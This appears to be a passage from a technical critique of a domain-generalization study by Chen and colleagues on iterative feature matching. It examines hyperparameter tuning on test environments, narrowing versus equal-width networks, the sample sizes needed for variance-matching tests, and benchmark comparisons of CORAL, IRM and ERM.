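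IRM did no better than ERM. The lower bound for IRM doesn't explain this, because it assumes linearly independent spurious means, and here each digit's signature is the same in every training environment. For a single mixture of the noise pixels, IRM's test and the matching test are then equivalent, because the best weight on a mixture depends on its mean divided by its variance. With the mean fixed, the weight stays the same only if the variance does. IRM's poor result therefore probably comes from the practical penalty that replaces its condition during training.

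### Does shrinking the layers matter?

In the theory, the number of features shrinks step by step, so Chen and colleagues checked whether a narrowing network does better than one with layers of equal width. In the 128-50-24 network, matching at every layer improved on last-layer CORAL by 10.3 points with separate groups of environments and 12.7 points with all the environments. In the 24-24-24 network, the gains were 3.4 and 3.2 points. They conclude that shrinking the feature dimensions is crucial to the advantage of multi-layer matching.

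They also write that the equal-width network doesn't improve significantly on last-layer CORAL. This is true in comparison with the one-layer network, which reached 69.1%. But the gain over last-layer CORAL in the same 24-24-24 network is about seven times its standard error over the five runs, so matching at several layers helps there too, though much less.

The two networks differ in size as well as in how gradually they shrink the features. Each image has 812 pixels with the extra row, so the 128-50-24 network has more than five times as many weights as the 24-24-24 network, which shrinks the features from 812 to 24 in its first layer. A third network with three layers of 128 features would have been useful for separating the effect of size from the effect of narrowing.

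The narrowing also differs from the reduction in the theorem, where IFM removes spurious directions and keeps all the invariant ones. In these images, the invariant directions would include every ordinary pixel. A layer with 24 features has to discard most of the invariant information too, and the classification loss determines which part it keeps. The result supports the practical suggestion of matching features at several layers of a narrowing network, but it doesn't test whether each layer halves the number of spurious directions.

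### Choosing settings by test accuracy

To tune the methods, Chen and colleagues tried four learning rates and four strengths for each penalty, and kept the values with the highest average accuracy on the test environments. In domain generalization, the test environments are supposed to be unseen, so *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends reducing the risk that information about them leaks into the evaluation.

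The leak matters because the right penalty strength is hard to find without the test environments. In the digit experiment, the noise row carries the correct signature in every training environment, so a classifier that uses it would probably score higher on held-out training images, or even on a whole held-out training environment, than one that ignores it. We would then choose a weak penalty, and the classifier would fail on the test environments. The experiments show that some setting of each matching method works well, but not that a developer could find that setting without the test environments.

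Choosing settings by test accuracy also favours methods with more settings to try. If Chen and colleagues tried every combination, they ran four for ERM, 16 each for IRM and CORAL, and 64 each for IFM and CORAL+ON. The gaps in the digit table are too large for this to explain them all, and IRM and CORAL had the same number of combinations there. IFM's lead over CORAL in the Gaussian test is more doubtful.

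*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a strategy for choosing its settings. The paper introduces DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets and three ways of choosing settings, and finds that carefully tuned ERM matched the state of the art. Many researchers now choose settings using only the training environments. For example, *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares ways of choosing a saved model from 540 training runs of CORAL, ERM, IRM and two other methods. Its baseline is choosing by accuracy on the training environments.

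The error bars in the experiments show only the variation across five training seeds, because Chen and colleagues generated each dataset once. The probability in their theorem is over the random matrices G_e, but the experiments use a single draw of these matrices. Another draw could widen or narrow the gaps between methods. Repeating the experiments on new datasets would have taken little compute, since no run took more than ten minutes on one GPU.

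The data also meet the invariance assumption by construction, because the 12 groups of digits come from the same collection and, apart from chance, differ only in the noise row. Chen and colleagues accordingly write only that practitioners may benefit from feature matching when their data resemble the model.

### How many records does the matching test need?

With 1,000 records, IFM can miss a real difference in variance. The hardest case is when only one spurious direction remains, because the margin in the published proof doesn't apply to a single direction.

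Suppose IFM started with 32 spurious features, has one spurious direction left, and compares two new environments. In the Gaussian test, each environment's variance along this direction is a sum of 32 squared standard normal variables, with mean 32 and standard deviation 8. The difference between the two variances therefore has a standard deviation of 8√2, or about 11.3.

The estimate of a variance v from n Gaussian records has a standard error of v√(2/n). With v = 32 and n = 1,000, this is 1.4, and the standard error of the difference between two environments is 2.0. (This uses both classes, after subtracting each class's mean. With one class alone, it would be 2.9.)

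A natural test rejects a direction if the estimated difference is more than two standard errors from zero, or about 4 here. The estimated difference has a standard deviation of √(11.3² + 2.0²), or 11.5, so it falls within 4 of zero about 28% of the time, and the test then misses the spurious direction. With three separate pairs, the test would have to miss it in all three, which happens about 2% of the time. But three pairs require six environments for the last round instead of two, which raises the total from 12 to 16, one more than the largest number in the experiment.

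More comparisons also make it easier to lose an invariant feature. An invariant direction fails a two-standard-error test about 5% of the time and fails at least one of three such tests about 13% of the time. Raising the threshold to three standard errors reduces the 13% to below 1%, but the spurious direction then passes all three tests about 7% of the time.

An algorithm given r can avoid the threshold by keeping the r directions with the smallest mismatch. This works well in the Gaussian test because the invariant features have a variance of only 1, so the estimated difference in their variances is typically about 0.06. A spurious direction would have a smaller mismatch than a given invariant direction less than 1% of the time. But this advantage depends on the units, and if we rescaled every feature to have an average variance of 1, as practitioners often do, the rate would rise to about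 11%.

Sampling error can also leave a small spurious weight in an otherwise invariant feature. Suppose that, by chance, the estimated variance of x₁ is 0.06 higher in the first environment, and the estimated variance of a spurious direction s is 11.3 lower. The mixture x₁ + 0.07·s then matches better than x₁ alone, because the two differences cancel. If s has mean 3.2 and variance 32, a classifier that uses this mixture in place of one of the three invariant features has about 94% accuracy after the flip, compared with 95.8% for the invariant predictor. This loss shrinks as the number of records grows.

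The number of records matters more when there are many spurious features. The typical difference in variance grows with √d_s, while its standard error grows with d_s/√n, so the ratio of the two is √(n/d_s). The table shows how often the two-standard-error test misses the last spurious direction:

| Spurious features | Records per environment | Missed with one pair | Missed with three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
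| 32 | 100 | 68% | 31% |
| 32 | 1,000 | 28% | 2% |
| 32 | 10,000 | 9% | Below 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 84% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 31,250 | 28% | 2% |

To keep the test equally reliable, we have to increase the number of records per environment in proportion to the number of spurious features. The logarithm in the theorem applies only to the number of environments, so a collection of hospitals with a few hundred pneumonia patients each could have enough hospitals for IFM but too few patients.

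The size of the adversary's matrices also matters more than in the theorem, where it enters only through a logarithm. Suppose every environment shares an extra variance of 1,000 in each of the 32 spurious directions. This shared variance cancels when we subtract the true covariances, but it raises the standard error of the estimated difference from 2 to about 65. The real difference is still about 11, so comparing one pair of environments fails to detect it about 95% of the time. With limited data, IFM works best when most of the spurious variance differs between environments.

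### Feature matching on standard benchmarks

Recent studies don't show a consistent advantage for feature matching over ERM. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) reuses the results of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz on PACS, where CORAL is slightly ahead of ERM, at 86.2% against 85.5%. Three other matching methods, MMD, DANN and CDANN, are behind ERM, at 84.6%, 83.6% and 82.6%. When researchers rerun the comparison, CORAL's lead can disappear. In *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026), CORAL is behind ERM on PACS, at 82.9% against 84.1%, but ahead on VLCS, at 75.6% against 74.5%. In *Moment Alignment* (2025), CORAL is behind ERM on VLCS, at 76.4% against 77.2%, and almost level with it on a set of digits rotated by different angles, at 98.0% against 97.8%. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes the field's focus on rigorous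 evaluation to the strength of tuned ERM.

Colored MNIST is the closest of these benchmarks to the flip test, because a digit's colour predicts its label in training and the correlation reverses in one test environment. *Moment Alignment* reports 10.1% for ERM and 10.2% for CORAL in that environment, so both rely almost entirely on colour. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) attributes CORAL's failure on this dataset to ignoring the labels. Each colour is about equally common in both training environments, so a method that compares colours without separating the classes finds no difference. Within a class, the more common colour accounts for 90% of digits in one environment and 80% in the other, a difference that the label-conditional matching of Chen and colleagues could detect. However, using the labels doesn't guarantee good results on photographs. CDANN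 also uses them, and it had the lowest accuracy of the four matching methods on PACS.
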